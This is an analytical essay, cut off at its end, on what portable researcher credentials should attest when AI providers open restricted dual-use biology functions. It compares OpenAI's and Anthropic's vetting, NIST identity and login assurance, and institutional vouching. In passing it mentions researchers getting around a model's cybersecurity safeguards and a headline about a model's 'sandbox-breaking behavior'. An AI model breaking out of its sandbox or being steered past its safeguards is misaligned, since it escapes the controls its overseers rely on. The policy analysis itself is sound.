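# What a Portable Researcher Credential Should Attest, and How Far AI Providers Should Trust It

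## What a portable researcher credential is, and how AI providers vet researchers today

A portable researcher credential is a record that one body has vetted a scientist, so that several AI developers can rely on the same vetting when the scientist asks for biological help they withhold from the public. The need for one is recent. Developers of the most capable models now restrict much of what the models can do in biology because the knowledge involved can be dual-use, meaning useful both for beneficial research and for causing harm. Knowledge that helps a vaccine laboratory, for example, can also help someone who wants to cause disease. Each developer then does its own vetting of researchers and reopens some of the restricted functions to those it has vetted.

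Suppose a virologist who runs a small vaccine laboratory at a university wants access to restricted AI functions from both OpenAI and Anthropic. For OpenAI, she documents who she is, where she works, that she may apply on the university's behalf, and what the research is for, and the university accepts a set of contractual duties. She then has to start again with Anthropic, whose checks will mostly find the same things. A credential could spare her this repetition, but each company would still have to decide which functions to open to her. Much of the difficulty with the idea comes from confusing the checks with that decision.

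Vetting helps an AI provider learn about the person behind a request, because the wording of the request reveals little. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains why wording is weak evidence in biology. Making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Someone with bad intentions can present a dangerous task as ordinary research, and Anthropic expects capable adversaries to do so.

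Refusing a legitimate researcher and approving a dangerous one can both do harm. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the company's Mythos 5.1 model designed proteins to bind to 12 chosen targets, and that nearly 50% of the designs worked, where 10 to 15% is typical in the field. Two outside organisations tested the designs. The figures come from the model's vendor, but a laboratory denied access to such a model probably does lose something. In its *System Card* (2026) for the same model, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. With some uncertainty, it also judged that the model fell short of replacing the rare experts needed to make a novel one.

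### The vocabulary

A credential is a record, usually digitally signed, in which one party states something about a person for others to rely on. The issuer, which could be a university, a professional society or a government agency, checks the facts and signs the record. The holder is the researcher who receives the credential and presents it. A relying provider is an AI developer or tool host that accepts a credential issued by someone else. A relying provider can tell from the signature that the issuer made the record and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the issuer checked the facts carefully.

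A credential can hold several claims, such as "employed by this university", each resting on different evidence. Every claim has a scope, meaning the functions, purposes, providers and period to which it applies. Some scopes are easy to write down, such as permission to use a protein-design function at one provider, for one vaccine project, until the end of June. The scope of an employment claim is easier to forget. The claim holds for as long as the job lasts, and it covers no functions.

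AI providers that rely on a credential must treat authentication and authorization separately. Authentication establishes whether the person at the keyboard is the person who was vetted. It depends on identity proofing, which is checking that people are who they say they are before issuing a credential, and on holder binding, a technical link that lets only the vetted person present the credential afterwards. Authorization determines whether that person may do a particular thing. A hospital badge can prove to a pharmacist that the woman at the counter is a staff radiologist, but however good the badge is, he must still decide whether radiologists may sign out the drug she wants.

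A researcher credential might carry five kinds of claim:

- Identity: the holder is a particular, real person.
- Affiliation: a named institution employs the holder or has some other stated tie to them.
- Training: the holder completed a given course, in biosafety for instance, on a given date.
- Trustworthiness: someone who knows the holder's record judges them unlikely to misuse what they receive.
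- Authorization: the holder may use this function, for this purpose, until this date.

Identity, affiliation and training are attribute claims, meaning facts about the holder that an issuer can look up. An authorization claim records a decision that someone had to have the authority to make. Trustworthiness fits neither category well, because it is worded as a fact but is really a prediction about conduct. In practice it often takes the form of vouching, where an institution states that it knows a researcher and takes some responsibility for what they do.

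A capability tier is a group of model functions that a provider opens to the same class of users because the functions carry similar misuse risk. General clearance is the mistake of treating a credential as permission for every restricted function, regardless of what the credential attests. The companies' programmes do not use this vocabulary, but it describes their admission terms fairly well.

### How OpenAI vets

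OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is both an application form and a contract. One person submits it, but the customer is an organisation. Approval covers biological work on the models OpenAI calls mainline.

OpenAI sets four requirements. The application must be accurate and complete. OpenAI must be able to verify the applicant's identity, affiliation and authority to apply on behalf of the organisation or its proposed users. The research must have a biological purpose that fits the institution's mission. And the applicant must be willing to supply further documents on request, both before approval and during access.

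Identity and affiliation are attribute claims that an outside issuer could supply. Authority to apply is also a fact, but it concerns the applicant's standing within the university, not their science. The fourth criterion, whether a purpose fits an institution's mission, takes judgement, and none of the four covers training.

After approval, the customer may use the programme only for the activities it described in its application. A university admitted for diagnostic work, for example, does not gain permission for the other activities on OpenAI's wide list of those that can qualify, which includes vaccine and drug development, bioinformatics, public-health work, regulatory compliance and supervised teaching. In the terms defined above, OpenAI grants an authorization claim and takes its scope from the application.

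The contract is strictest about insider risk, the danger that someone with legitimate access misuses it or lets it leak. The terms refer to misconduct policies with reporting channels, such as anonymous reporting or whistleblower protection. They also cover baseline controls, including periodic access reviews, separation of duties for privileged roles, and background checks where appropriate. The customer names a lead who monitors insider threats and oversees use of the programme. The customer must notify OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse, and must report in writing any change that makes its application out of date.

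These duties fall on the institution. OpenAI need never meet the doctoral student who uses the model; it relies on the university to know her, monitor her use and report problems. That comes close to vouching for her. The university must also indemnify OpenAI against third parties' claims for damage arising from use that breaches the terms, unless it is a government body legally barred from agreeing to this. This arrangement is a practical obstacle to portability, largely separate from cryptography, because a university that has signed OpenAI's terms has promised Anthropic nothing. A credential that recorded only "vetted by OpenAI" would omit the promises that made the vetting useful.

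OpenAI may also suspend or end access at its sole discretion, ask for more assurances, or impose new conditions. It can change the terms by posting an update with reasonable notice. The phrase "Approved Access Credentials" in the indemnity clause may cause confusion. It appears to mean the customer's means of access to OpenAI's own programme, and nothing in the terms suggests that another company would honour these credentials.

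OpenAI has a separate route to a model called GPT-Rosalind for organisations that need its most capable biological models for frontier life sciences research. Admission to one of its biology programmes does not admit a university to the other. Another company has even less reason to treat OpenAI's approval as sufficient for access to its own strongest tools.

OpenAI offered its earlier *Life Science Research Special Access Program* only to select institutions that already had service agreements, and they had to ask their account representative for an application. The newer form also accepts organisations without an existing agreement and puts them under OpenAI's standard services agreement. For the special access programme, OpenAI considers the intended use and a range of governance and safety indicators, including biosafety and security controls.

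OpenAI said that under the earlier programme, its models may give approved customers more detailed answers in dual-use areas but still block output associated with weaponization or other acute risks. The usage policies still apply, and OpenAI continues to monitor for abuse. This is a good design because it reduces the harm from a vetting mistake. If OpenAI admits the wrong customer, that customer gets the dual-use detail, but the models still block weaponization output.

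### How Anthropic vets

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 and describes them as two configurations of the same system. Fable is open to everyone. Safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems, check for requests in restricted areas, and when one detects restricted biology, the request goes to Opus 5, a less capable model in this field. Mythos has more permissive safeguards, and only vetted individuals and organisations can use it directly. Vetted users therefore get looser filters on the same underlying model that the public uses.

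This arrangement restricts professional biologists more than anyone else. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it deliberately blocked almost all biology requests so that people in other fields could use the model while work on the filters continued. In August it retrained the classifier, which cut the number of biology requests diverted to Opus 5 by about 85% in its own tests. This helped students, clinicians and people asking about lab results or symptoms, but requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design were still diverted.

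The next version, Fable 5.2, was released in November and blocked about 40% fewer biology requests than 5.1 in Anthropic's early testing. It still blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Each refinement has unblocked more people whose questions were plainly harmless, and those still blocked are increasingly working scientists with dual-use questions. A better classifier would do little for these scientists, who need a way to show who they are and what their work is for.

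Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program lets professionals use Mythos with safeguards adapted to research and development in the life sciences. It also covers Opus and Sonnet, Anthropic's less capable model families, with safeguards that are more permissive for biology than the ordinary ones. Anthropic specifies that all other safeguards stay in place. Cybersecurity has a separate verification programme, so a biologist who passes the life-sciences check has the same access to hacking tools as the general public.

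Anthropic developed the programme in partnership with the US government, and the two had enrolled the first participants by the time of the September release. Mythos 5.1 was then available only to some US organisations, and Anthropic was coordinating with the government on admitting more, both in the US and abroad. By 9 November, Anthropic was describing the programme as recently expanded and inviting organisations in biomedical research to apply (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

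Anthropic has published less than OpenAI about what an applicant must show. Its September announcement lists no requirements. In its usage policy, the company says only that its programmes with adjusted safeguards are subject to "program-specific eligibility criteria". This shows that Anthropic sets its criteria programme by programme, but an outside issuer could not learn from it which claims to put in a credential.

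Anthropic also verifies scientists for a different purpose, to decide who can join a subscription plan. In August 2026 it announced a one-year plan with 10,000 seats for scientists around the world. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, which have five times the usage limits, cost $15 a month. Applicants must be principal investigators (the scientists who lead laboratories) or hold an equivalent post, at an academic or nonprofit research institution. Once Anthropic has verified them, they can add the researchers in their labs.

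Verification under this plan gives researchers only a discount. Those in biology and chemistry stay on Opus-class models, and Fable still blocks their professional biology and drug-development queries, as it does everyone's. The virologist from the opening example could have a verified account and seats for her whole lab without gaining access to any restricted function. Anthropic would verify her but let her choose who gets the other seats, so her postdocs would be vetted even less than she was. That is sensible for subsidised subscriptions, but it would be a poor basis for granting access to dual-use biology, where a provider would want to know something about each person who receives it.

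Researchers who outgrow the plan can apply for credits worth up to $50,000 per project from Anthropic's AI for Science programme. The vetting is more thorough than the plan's. Anthropic assesses the team's credentials, its attachment to a research institution and the scientific case, and screens the proposal to make sure that the research could not enable harmful applications. Successful applicants still get no access to non-public models, which Anthropic says is because the programme is free and high in volume. A team can therefore pass a biosecurity screen at Anthropic and still have to apply separately to use Mythos. The screen covered one project for one purpose, and Anthropic does not treat it as approval for anything else, though this probably looks like bureaucracy to the researcher.

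### No credential in common

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentions in these terms and announcements a credential that both would accept, or says it would accept another AI developer's vetting in place of its own. On that evidence, they have no shared credential in use, and the virologist has to apply to each company separately. Google DeepMind also has a trusted access programme, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence*, a report from the Financial Times, so she would have to apply a third time if she wanted Google's models as well. Outside the companies, there is a prototype called KYR-Bio, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, has proposed tiers of access.

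Anthropic and OpenAI are both willing to rely on an employer's checks on its own staff. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an event in June that staff at pharmaceutical companies handle dangerous biological material all the time under their companies' own protocols, and that "we can piggyback on those protocols". OpenAI's insider-risk terms already rely on the customer's internal controls in a similar way. Neither company yet accepts a third party's signed statement in place of part of the application.

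Part of the reason may be that the programmes vet different things. OpenAI's biology form admits an organisation for stated purposes. Anthropic's subscription plan verifies one senior scientist, and its Mythos programmes take both individuals and organisations. A claim that satisfies one programme would often be about the wrong subject for another. For example, a provider that knows a university has a named insider-risk lead still cannot tell whether a particular postdoc works there.

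The programmes also change quickly. Anthropic's life-sciences route went from its first participants to an open application form within about three months. A credential that recorded admission to one company's programme as it then stood would soon be out of date. Facts about the person last longer. The virologist's identity will be the same next year, and her employment probably will be too, so those are the obvious facts for an issuer to check on behalf of every provider.

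## What verified identity establishes

An issuer would establish the virologist's identity through identity proofing, and the more thorough the proofing, the more a provider can rely on the result. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describe linking an online user to a real-life person only "to some degree of assurance". NIST wrote the guidelines for federal agencies and the companies that check identities for them, but the issuer of a researcher credential could adopt them too. AI providers would then know which checks a "verified" researcher had passed.

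In identity proofing, the issuer first collects documents and details that distinguish one person from everyone else it serves. It then confirms that the documents are genuine and that the details match an authoritative record, such as a licensing agency's. Finally, it confirms that the applicant is the person the documents belong to. NIST's core details are a government identifier such as a passport number, a name, a date of birth and an address. They do not include employer, profession or nationality. NIST also leaves out of scope whether a person is suitable for the service they want.

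### Three levels of assurance

NIST grades identity documents as fair, strong or superior, based on how carefully the issuing body checks people and how well others can validate the result. An employee card can count as fair evidence. Strong evidence carries a photograph or other biometric, and its issuer works under regulatory or public oversight. Superior evidence, such as a passport with a chip, also carries the issuer's digital signature. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* combines these grades into three levels, IAL1 to IAL3.

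| Level | Documents | How the issuer ties them to the applicant | What NIST designed it to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One piece of fair evidence or better | Online or in person; returning a code sent to an address linked to the document can be enough | Automated mass sign-ups, invented people, use of leaked personal details |
| IAL2 | One fair and one strong, two strong, or one superior | Online or in person; online, the applicant must show ownership of every document | Also basic forgery, stolen documents and simple deception |
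| IAL3 | Same as IAL2 | On site, with a trained agent attending; the issuer keeps a biometric sample | Also advanced forgery and deception, and later denial by the applicant |

At IAL1, a provider can be fairly sure that the virologist exists, but less sure that the applicant is her rather than someone holding her documents. IAL2 removes much of that doubt but still allows online checks, and NIST concedes that every kind of remote proofing is in some way vulnerable to forged images and video, which AI tools have made easier to produce. IAL3 rules out remote proofing but depends on the honesty of the agent, so NIST requires issuers to guard against collusion by their own staff.

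NIST also sets error limits for the tools, and some are looser than one might expect. An automated document scanner may accept up to one in ten fraudulent documents and reject up to one in ten genuine ones. A tool that matches one face against one photograph may make at most one false match in 10,000 and one false rejection in 100. These limits apply to single tools, and issuers combine several, so a forged document that passes the scanner can still fail when the issuer compares its details with official records.

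Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them with forged documents, and the scanner's error rates are exactly at NIST's limits. It catches nine forgeries and misses one, but rejects 99 of the 990 honest applicants. More than nine in ten of the people it rejects are therefore honest. AI providers should not treat a failed identity check as a sign of bad intent, and issuers need a way to correct mistakes. NIST recommends trained staff, whom it calls trusted referees, for applicants who cannot complete the usual process.

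### A real person, the right person and the person at the keyboard

A provider that sees "identity verified" may conclude that a real person of that name exists, that the applicant was that person, and that the same person is now using the model. The first conclusion is wrong if the researcher was invented. The second is wrong if the applicant used a stolen passport, even though the passport's owner exists. The third is wrong if a virologist lets a colleague work under her login, even though the issuer identified her correctly.

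Identity proofing addresses existence and naming, on the day the issuer does it. After that, a provider depends on holder binding. Terbu, Lodderstedt and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID for Verifiable Presentations 1.0*, a technical standard for presenting digital credentials, describe three forms of it:

- Cryptographic: the holder proves control of the same private key, a secret that stays with the holder, when receiving the credential and when presenting it.
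- Biometric: the holder shows a matching face or fingerprint, as with the portrait in a mobile driving licence.
- Claims-based: the holder proves that details such as name and date of birth match, for example by showing another credential. A diploma can work this way.

A guide for developers of identity-wallet services from BMI, the German interior ministry, warns that checking the issuer's signature alone is not enough. The provider relying on the credential must also check a proof made with the holder's key, and must send a fresh random number with each request so that nobody can reuse an old proof. Without the key check, anyone with a copy of the credential could use it. Yet *SD-JWT VC* (2026), a draft credential format from the Internet Engineering Task Force, makes that check optional for the party relying on the credential. AI providers should require it for access to restricted biology.

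The strength of the holder's login is separate from how thoroughly the issuer checked her identity. NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels* grade logins from AAL1 to AAL3. A password is enough at AAL1, and NIST recommends a new login at least every 30 days. AAL2 requires two factors, and NIST recommends a new login every 24 hours. AAL3 requires a phishing-resistant login using a key that cannot leave its hardware. It also requires a new login at least every 12 hours, and NIST recommends ending a session after 15 idle minutes. If an issuer met the virologist in person at IAL3 but then let her log in with only a password, much of the work of checking her identity would be wasted.

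Even AAL3 shows control of a device, not who is using it. NIST intends its login protections to stop theft, not a user who knowingly shares access, and acknowledges that very few technical controls can detect or prevent this. Detecting and preventing sharing therefore depends on contracts, monitoring and the holder's own interest in keeping her access.

### What identification buys

Verified identity mainly lets a provider hold someone to account. NIST's example of an action that calls for such accountability is changing the rate at which a dam releases water. If a provider finds that someone has misused a biological function, it can give the university or the police a verified name. The prospect of being named may also deter some people, probably most strongly those with a career to lose, which includes most researchers.

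A verified name and date of birth also let a provider check sanctions lists, the official lists of people and organisations that businesses may not deal with. The date of birth helps avoid flagging innocent people who share a name with someone listed. Because the lists change, a claim that someone was not listed can go out of date. The credential should therefore carry the verified identity, and the provider can check it against the current lists whenever it needs to.

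Identification also helps limit each person to one account. Without it, a banned user can return under another name, or a user can spread a suspicious series of requests over several accounts. NIST requires issuers that allow multiple accounts per person to record which accounts belong to the same person. Issuers may also compare a new applicant's face with those of everyone already enrolled, provided that no more than one search in 1,000 produces a false match. A human must review any match before the issuer refuses enrolment, because different people, such as twins, can match.

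This uniqueness holds only among the people one issuer serves. If a university and a professional society both issue credentials, the virologist could hold one from each, and two providers might not realise that they have the same user. A common identifier would solve this, but it would also let the providers combine their records of her research. I would accept that for a narrow purpose, such as sharing a ban for confirmed misuse, but not for routine use.

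### From "identified" to "safe"

A provider that relaxes its safeguards because a user has proved her identity is relying on an argument like this:

1. The issuer identified the right person.
2. That person is the one using the restricted function.
3. If she misuses it, the provider will find out and trace the misuse to her.
4. Because she knows this, she will not misuse it.

With IAL3 proofing and a hardware key, the issuer will nearly always identify the applicant correctly, and that person will usually be the one logging in. But someone who wants access in order to cause harm has far more reason than an ordinary applicant to use a false identity or a borrowed login, so a low average error rate understates how often the check fails for the people it is most important to stop.

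Tracing misuse is harder. A verified name helps only after someone has noticed a problem, and any harm would happen away from the provider's systems, perhaps much later. Tracing also depends on how long the provider keeps its records. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company requires 30-day retention of customer data for that model. If a provider deleted its records after 30 days, an investigator a year later would have the user's name but not what she had asked.

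Deterrence fails for people who do not mind being caught, who expect to be out of the law's reach, or who think nobody will notice. They are surely a tiny share of applicants, but restrictions on dual-use biology exist largely because of them. A passport check cannot pick them out, and screening for intent is a separate process with its own weaknesses. Even if deterrence worked on everyone, a verified user would not necessarily be safe, because an honest researcher can still make a mistake or let dangerous results leak.

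Verified identity makes other safeguards more effective but cannot replace them. Monitoring is more useful when a provider knows who the user is, and a provider that stops monitoring because it has verified a user's identity loses most of the benefit of verifying it.

### Should a credential carry nationality?

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from both models, whether they were inside or outside the United States. The order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable worldwide the next day.

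Anthropic says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. It did not concern biology or the conduct of any foreign user, but biologists probably lost access too. Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals* lists biology researchers among the limited group with access to Mythos, although Anthropic later mentioned only partners in cyber defence.

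The argument for including a nationality claim is that a provider facing such an order otherwise has to shut everyone out. If Mythos users had held credentials with this claim, Anthropic might have kept the eligible ones online. Such orders could also return. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model. A source told Gold (2026), in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model after US government bans foreign*, that officials had earlier suggested using an executive order to ban foreign nationals from working on such models, though the proposal never reached a draft. An issuer that has already inspected a passport could record nationality with little extra work, and providers would not each have to collect a copy.

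Privacy technology weakens one objection to including nationality in the credential. The IETF format lets a holder choose which claims to release, within limits set by the issuer, so the virologist could prove her identity without revealing her nationality. But that choice offers little protection if a provider requires disclosure for access. Once the credential includes nationality, companies and governments will find it easy to demand, and a claim added for one legal emergency could become a routine reason to refuse access.

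Nationality is also poor evidence about misuse. It does not show what a scientist intends or how well her laboratory controls its materials, and many laboratories depend on colleagues from abroad. A passport does not always settle the legal question either, because people can hold two nationalities and US export rules ordinarily treat lawful permanent residents much as they treat citizens. Anthropic already applies a different test to organisations. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*, it refuses those more than 50% owned by entities in countries it considers adversarial. That rule concerns who controls a customer, so Anthropic can apply it without knowing any employee's nationality.

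On balance, the standard credential should not include nationality. Researchers who want protection against another sudden order could obtain a separate, dated claim recording their citizenship and residence status, and providers should ask for it only when a law requires it. If an order takes effect the same evening, however, the claim would help only researchers who already hold it. This arrangement would also have done nothing for most of Fable's users, who would never have had a researcher credential.

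### When an agent uses the login

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to carry out a multi-step task with little supervision. If the virologist leaves one running overnight under her login, the provider may receive hundreds of requests under her credential, none of which she typed. The credential still attests only her identity. NIST's proofing guidelines use "person" only for natural persons, so an issuer cannot identity-proof the agent. With holder binding, the provider also learns that someone with her key opened the session, but not whether she wrote, read or would have approved a particular request.

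The login rules fit agents badly. At AAL3, the user must show that she means to log in, but this doesn't show that she intends everything an agent does afterwards. NIST's idle limit depends on activity from the user, so a provider that cannot tell her activity from the agent's might keep a session open after she has left. The 12-hour limit would still end the session, which helps security but is inconvenient for anyone running a two-day analysis.

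Shared tools make the problem worse. Suppose the laboratory connects an agent to the virologist's account and lets everyone use it. The provider would then see a visiting student's question as coming from the virologist. National Law Review raises the same problem for export controls: companies may have to control who can reach a restricted model through internal tools and autonomous agents, because foreign nationals could use it indirectly. If something goes wrong, the provider will trace the request to the virologist, who may be responsible for it under her contract but may know nothing about it.

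A better arrangement would give each agent its own identifier, linked to the virologist's credential and valid for one task and a short period. The laboratory's system would record who set the task, and the provider would log the agent separately from her. For the most sensitive functions, the provider could also require her to confirm a request herself before the agent continues, even if the work has to wait until morning.

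## What institutional affiliation and biosafety training establish

Even the strictest identity check does not show whether the virologist works at a university or knows how to handle a virus safely. Her university can supply evidence of both, but the reliability of that evidence depends on how well the university keeps its records and how closely it checks its own people. Universities differ considerably in both.

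### Four grades of affiliation evidence

Evidence of affiliation ranges from a working email address to a signed promise to answer for someone's conduct. The table starts with the weakest.

| Evidence | What it shows | What it leaves open | When it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of an institutional email address | The person could read mail sent there on the day of the check | Whether they are staff, a student, a graduate or a guest | When they leave, unless someone repeats the check |
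| Directory entry with a role | The institution lists them in a broad category | Their field, project and seniority | When the role changes and the directory does not |
| Federated login with a stated assurance level | The institution recognised them at that login and states how far to rely on its records | Whether they work in biology, and how they behave | Some time after they leave, depending on the institution's own rules |
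| Vouching with accepted responsibility | The institution endorses this person for this use and accepts consequences | How carefully it looked | When the project, role or supervisor changes |

*Moving from Identifier to Identity for Researchers* (Lloyd, 2026) describes the email check that academic publishers use. The person clicks a link or enters a code sent to the address, which proves only that they control the address. Lloyd, whose company sells identity services, recommends repeating the check periodically to catch people who have left their institution and lost their mailbox. Repeating it does not catch graduates whose university lets them keep their addresses.

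A directory entry also gives a person's role, but only in broad categories. The standard field for universities defined by Internet2 (2016), a US consortium, allows eight values: faculty, student, staff, alum, member, affiliate, employee and library-walk-in. According to AAF, the Australian login federation, "member" covers all students and staff as well as honorary staff and visiting scholars. "Faculty" means academic or research staff in any subject, so a provider that opened a biology function to every faculty login would admit historians as well as virologists.

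In a federated login, the virologist signs in with her own university, which sends the provider a signed message about her. National federations set the rules for these messages, and a service called eduGAIN links the federations so that logins can work across countries. The REFEDS Assurance Framework (REFEDS, 2023), a common standard for the federations, lets universities state how far a provider can rely on the message. It grades identity checks as low, medium or high. At "low", the university has only the person's own word for who they are. At "high", it has checked the security features of an identity document and confirmed with a trusted source that the identity exists. A separate value, "local-enterprise", means that the university considers its checks good enough for its own critical systems, such as those that manage spending or student records. A provider that relies on this value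 accepts the university's judgment of how much risk is tolerable in place of its own.

The framework also grades how current an affiliation is. The university can state that the role in the message is at most 31 days, or at most one working day, behind its official records. Both periods start when the university updates the record, which may be long after the person has stopped working there. Suppose a postdoc's contract ends on 30 June. Her university gives leavers a 60-day grace period, to 29 August, and the personnel office closes her record a week late. Under the 31-day grade, her login could still describe her as staff on 6 October, more than three months after she left, and the university would have kept to the standard. The one-day grade would shorten this delay by only about a month.

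REFEDS bundles these values into two profiles, Cappuccino for low-risk research uses and Espresso for those that need a verified identity. GÉANT's *What is RAF*, a short guide from the European research network, describes both as including an affiliation no more than a month out of date. But the full framework lets a university withhold a person's affiliation and still send either profile. An Espresso login can therefore provide strong evidence of someone's identity without showing where they work.

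Espresso may also be rare. KIT, the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, calls it very difficult to achieve. EUDAT, a European research-data service, gives an example of a German institution's login in which the affiliation is at most one working day behind the records, but the identity check reaches only "medium". Some logins also reach a service through an intermediary. Under GÉANT's *Guideline on the exchange of specific assurance information between Infrastructures*, the 31-day value then describes the person's tie to the intermediary, so a provider could see a current affiliation without learning anything recent about the person's tie to the university.

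A portable credential can also become outdated. The university sends a new message each time the virologist logs in, whereas a stored credential only shows what was true on the day it was issued. An affiliation claim therefore needs to expire quickly, or the provider needs a way to recheck it.

The value of vouching depends on what the institution accepts responsibility for. LAIFE (2023), Latvia's academic federation, makes a university responsible for the information it releases about a user. The university would be at fault if it wrongly listed the virologist as staff, but the rule does not make it responsible for what she does with a tool. REFEDS uses "vouch" even more narrowly, to mean that one verified person confirms another's identity. The duties in OpenAI's contract go much further than either, so a credential that records vouching should also record what the institution promised.

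### The "Know Your Scientist" proposal

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) makes the most detailed case for relying on institutions. It mainly concerns specialised biological tools, such as models that generate protein sequences. Nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein will be harmful, and software that looks for similarity to known pathogens misses new designs. The paper therefore proposes that companies hosting these tools also assess whether they can trust the user. It bases this proposal on the know-your-customer (KYC) rules in banking, under which a bank verifies a customer's identity, refuses people on sanctions lists and watches transactions for suspicious patterns.

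In the first of three tiers, a researcher applies through her own institution. The institution confirms her identity and role, evaluates the proposed use and vouches that it is legitimate. The host grants access based on endorsements from a list of institutions it accepts. This makes the institution a "trust anchor", a party whose checks the host relies on instead of repeating them.

Each host decides which institutions to trust. It might look for a biosafety committee, federally funded research, a good compliance record or an existing relationship, with stricter requirements for riskier tools. Access to a small protein model would require little, while a model that can design whole genomes might be open only to institutions with proven oversight. Some people would be ineligible even with their institution's support, including anyone on US sanctions lists or convicted under biological weapons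 laws.

An institution that repeatedly vouched for problem users, or ignored misconduct, could lose access for all its staff. Hosts would share lists of excluded users and institutions to stop them from moving to another provider.

Feldman and colleagues add two more tiers because the host can see what researchers do with a tool and their university cannot. In the second tier, the host screens outputs for similarity to known pathogens or hazardous functions, and can hold a flagged result for review. In the third, the host looks for patterns over time, such as repeated flagged results or use that does not fit the stated project. A person must review the case before the host suspends anyone. Feldman and colleagues argue that identity checks alone would miss gradual misuse, and that monitoring alone could not trace misuse to anyone.

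The tiers also depend on each other for information. Feldman and colleagues give the example of a flu vaccine designer who generates sequences resembling viral proteins. The screen flags them, a reviewer sees that they fit her declared purpose, and she carries on. The same sequences from someone who said he was studying mitochondrial genomes would get a closer review. This works only if the host knows the declared purpose, so a credential that attested only "employed by this university" would give the reviewer nothing to compare the sequences with.

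The evidence for the proposal is almost entirely analogy. The paper reports no pilot, and no figures on how much misuse such a system would catch or how many honest researchers it would turn away. Banking is an imperfect precedent because a bank has a legal duty to both check its customers and monitor their accounts, whereas this plan splits those jobs between two organisations and is voluntary at first. Some experts surveyed for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) cited know-your-customer (KYC) checks in finance as a success, while others pointed to their limits even there.

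The closest analogy is the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls access to dangerous pathogens and toxins in the United States. Laboratories in the program decide who works with the materials, as universities would for AI tools under the proposal, but the Department of Justice also runs a security risk assessment on individuals. The proposal's first tier has no equivalent beyond the exclusion lists, and the authors suggest federal vetting of individuals only for the riskiest models. The precedent therefore better supports institutional vetting backed by a government check than institutional vetting alone.

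Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot control models that people run on their own computers, that a state could set up a front institution, and that no access control fully solves the problem of a malicious insider. A university that could lose access for everyone because of one researcher has a strong reason to vet carefully, but also a reason to keep quiet when it finds misuse. The host's own monitoring reduces that danger, and treating universities that report promptly more leniently than those that conceal problems would also help.

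### What institutions already check

The proposal assumes that research institutions already vet their people through hiring, training and oversight, including biosafety and ethics review. They do, but mostly for other purposes. Hiring panels mainly assess whether a candidate can do the job, using publications, references and interviews, and some employers add a criminal-record check. Practice varies by country and by post, and a doctoral student or visiting scientist may join largely on one professor's recommendation. Even OpenAI's contract does not require background checks for everyone.

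Biosafety committees mainly review experiments. Many US institutions have one to apply the National Institutes of Health (NIH) guidelines on recombinant and synthetic genetic material. CITI Program, a large US provider of online research training, lists a course on these guidelines in its *Biosafety and Biosecurity (BSS) Advanced* catalogue. The course teaches administrators to determine how the guidelines classify an experiment, what review and containment it needs, and whether it is exempt. The committee's check on people can be fairly light. According to Portland State University's *What is the biosafety training requirement?*, everyone named on a research protocol must submit a training certificate before the committee approves it.

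These reviews deal with laboratory work, so a project done only on a computer may never reach the committee. A researcher might use an AI tool for months to explore designs before proposing an experiment, and the provider has to decide about access at the start, when the committee may know nothing about the project.

The premise is therefore stronger for some claims than for others. A university is well placed to confirm that the virologist works there, is competent and has a real project. Feldman and colleagues also say that institutions are better placed than providers to assess a researcher's intentions. That is probably true, since a provider has so little information, but neither hiring panels nor biosafety committees set out to assess intentions.

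*BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether AI models refuse the right biological requests, recommends opening one category of content to verified scientists under institutional oversight. It notes that nobody has systematically deployed affiliation-based verification for AI biosecurity, and the difficulties it lists include variation in institutions' oversight and capacity to monitor. A university that vouches for someone should therefore name the checks it made on that person, with dates. A provider could then see whether "vetted" meant a review of the project and a reference from a supervisor, or only a check that the person had an employment contract.

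### The head of a laboratory and everyone in it

A principal investigator is often the person at the university who knows a researcher best. Anthropic's subscription plan for scientists relies on this knowledge by letting a verified investigator add laboratory members. Universities also delegate to investigators. Brandeis University's *Biosafety Training*, for example, makes the investigator responsible for ensuring that laboratory members get the right training for their work.

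An investigator's status is still weak evidence about anyone else in the group. Membership shows that the investigator let someone in, perhaps after a long acquaintance or a single video call. The investigator also needs the work done, and may find it awkward to grant access to one student and refuse another. If the investigator moves to a new university, everyone whose access depended on that status has a claim of affiliation with a laboratory that no longer exists.

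For restricted biology, each member of a laboratory should hold their own credential. The university would attest the member's identity and employment or enrolment, and the investigator would add a dated statement that this person works in the group on a named project. The provider would then know who was using each account, and could remove one person without cutting off the whole laboratory. Anyone from outside the university could use the sponsorship route that Feldman and colleagues propose, in which an institution vets a visiting or independent researcher, oversees them and risks its own standing if things go wrong.

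### What a training certificate attests

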